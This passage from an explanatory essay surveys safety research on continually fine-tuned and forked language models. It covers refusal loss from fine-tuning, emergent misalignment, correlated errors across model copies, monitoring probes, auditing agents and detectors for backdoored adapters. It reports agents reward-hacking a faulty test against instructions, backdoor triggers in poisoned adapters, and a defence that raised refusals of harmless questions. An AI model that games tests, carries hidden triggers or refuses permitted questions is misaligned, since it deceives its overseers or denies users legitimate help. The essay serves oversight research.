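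The order of fine-tuning tasks also affects a model's safety. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-3-8B on programming, German summaries and science questions in all six orders. The share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 5.8% to an average of 33.5%, ranging from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order. Training on science questions first raised the share to only 10.4%, but when they came last, the model finished at 47.7% on average. Testing the effect of each task separately would have missed the effect of order.

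*SafeAnchor* (2026) points out that most defences were designed for a single round of training. Replay, which mixes old examples into new training, looks promising for several rounds. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 examples and also trained Llama to stay close to its original outputs on them. The model then fulfilled only 1.1% of harmful requests on average and learned the tasks about as well. However, on one test of harmless questions that sound dangerous, it refused 10.4% instead of 4.8%.

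*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) likewise found that replay preserved safety behaviour in three small models, even when some of the training data was harmful. These results support Chan's hope that a good solution to continual learning would protect a model's values along with its skills. But they cover at most three tasks, and a deployed model might go through thousands of updates.

A model trained on harmful data, such as insecure code, sometimes begins to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested 12 open models and found the effect consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. It usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. In 71% of the affected runs, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had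 learned. But a model that learns every day has no obvious stopping point. Tests on small models may also understate the risk for the large ones that companies would want to fork.

Monitoring a model's internal activity might reveal such changes sooner. Cao and colleagues built a probe, a simple formula that reads a property from a model's activations, to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. At the end of the request, the original probe still worked almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that fulfilled 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the reply began, the probe's separation between the two kinds of request had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others.

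A provider could use the first reading to block harmful requests and the second as a warning that a fork's refusals are weakening. These checks would take little enough compute to run after every update, which is why the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative favours research on them. Nobody yet knows whether a probe would still work after a fork had been learning for months.

### One flaw in every copy

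When instances share weights, a test result for one applies to all of them, but they also have the same weaknesses. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the risk that a single prompt or unusual case makes all the agents fail at once. If instances pool what they learn, a false lesson planted by one user could reach every instance in the next update, though a repair could spread just as quickly.

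*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured how often two copies of a Mistral model failed together on 6,000 retail and financial tasks. One copy failed on 39.4% of the tasks and the other on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3%, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. When at least one copy failed, both failed 90% of the time. Replacing the second copy with a Google model reduced this only to 79%. The second agent received the first one's work, so it may have inherited some errors, but failures also coincided when agents worked separately.

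Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent forecasters. For N agents whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.68, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Different models had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them were equivalent to 2.2. Adding more copies barely helps, because the effective number of forecasters can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. For copies of one model, that limit is about 1.5.

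Leading models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on Colombian legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

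These shared errors limit how well one model can check another. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the models' judgements.

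Forks of one base would probably be even more alike. In one of Kim and colleagues' datasets, two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Months of different experience might make forks less alike, as Patel expects. Until then, thousands of forks could share their base's flaws while each also develops its own.

A small change in shared instructions can also affect many copies. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents were given programming problems with a faulty test and told not to write code just to pass it. Only 7% of agents working alone broke this rule, but 33% of those in teams broke it in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. A further experiment showed that the cause was one line telling the teams that their code would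 be accepted if it passed the tests they could see.

### A release check or regular inspections?

In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel argues against writing today's release checks into law because the moment between training and deployment no longer matters as much if a base model changes every day. Patel thinks monthly or quarterly inspections would suit such a system better, if governments want to evaluate providers at all.

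But a release check still catches what is present at launch. A new base model may be much better at hacking than the last one, and millions of people can use it from the first day, so an inspection three months later would come too late to prevent misuse. Quarterly inspections would also take about 45 days on average to find a new fault, if faults are equally likely to appear on any day. A model that updates every five hours would go through more than 400 versions between inspections.

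Patel's argument therefore supports adding inspections more than it supports dropping release checks. Experts could examine each new base model before release, and software could test every update. The experts could then examine the model again every few months, or whenever the automated test results changed sharply.

### Who could inspect thousands of forks?

The provider is best placed to inspect forks that run on its own machines. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI tests each customer's fine-tuned model in 13 categories, such as self-harm and illegal acts, and blocks any model that fails too many examples in one category. Microsoft checks both the training data and the model. These checks follow a training job, so a fork that learned daily would need them daily. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform, which no longer accepts new users.

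AI auditors could take over some of the expert work. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 the training data and the model before and after fine-tuning. They tested it on eight deliberate attacks and five harmless training jobs. It detected 56.2% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, 2,000 updates a day would produce about 20 false alarms. Accidental safety loss from harmless training, which is probably the more common problem among ordinary companies, was harder to classify. Today's stronger models would probably be better at detecting both attacks and accidental safety loss.

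An outside inspector could test a random sample of forks. If all 300 forks in a sample pass, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all forks would fail. This would be a good test of a provider's procedures, but up to 20 of the 2,000 forks could still be unsafe. If a company runs a fork on its own servers, the provider may have no access to it, and an inspector would need the company's permission or legal authority to examine it.

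Adapters on a frozen base would make safety testing easier. Experts could examine the base once, and software could compare the base's replies with and without each adapter. If an adapter caused trouble, removing it would restore the tested model exactly. But a frozen base doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, since most of the models that lost their refusals in these experiments had learned through adapters.

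It may even be possible to screen adapters without running them. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) tested this for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Its method reduced each adapter to 20 numbers and separated poisoned adapters from clean ones with 100% accuracy on three small models. However, the detector was trained on known examples of poisoned adapters, so it might miss a new kind of attack.

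In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), an AI reviewer that read a one-page summary of the weight changes did worse. It found none of 48 tampered adapters, partly because the summary relied on a part of the network that these adapters did not change. When it compared the models' outputs instead, it found 41 of the 48 and wrongly flagged one of 48 clean adapters. Comparing outputs requires running each model, but by the earlier estimate, generating 10,000 replies from a full fork costs a few dollars, and an adapter would cost less.
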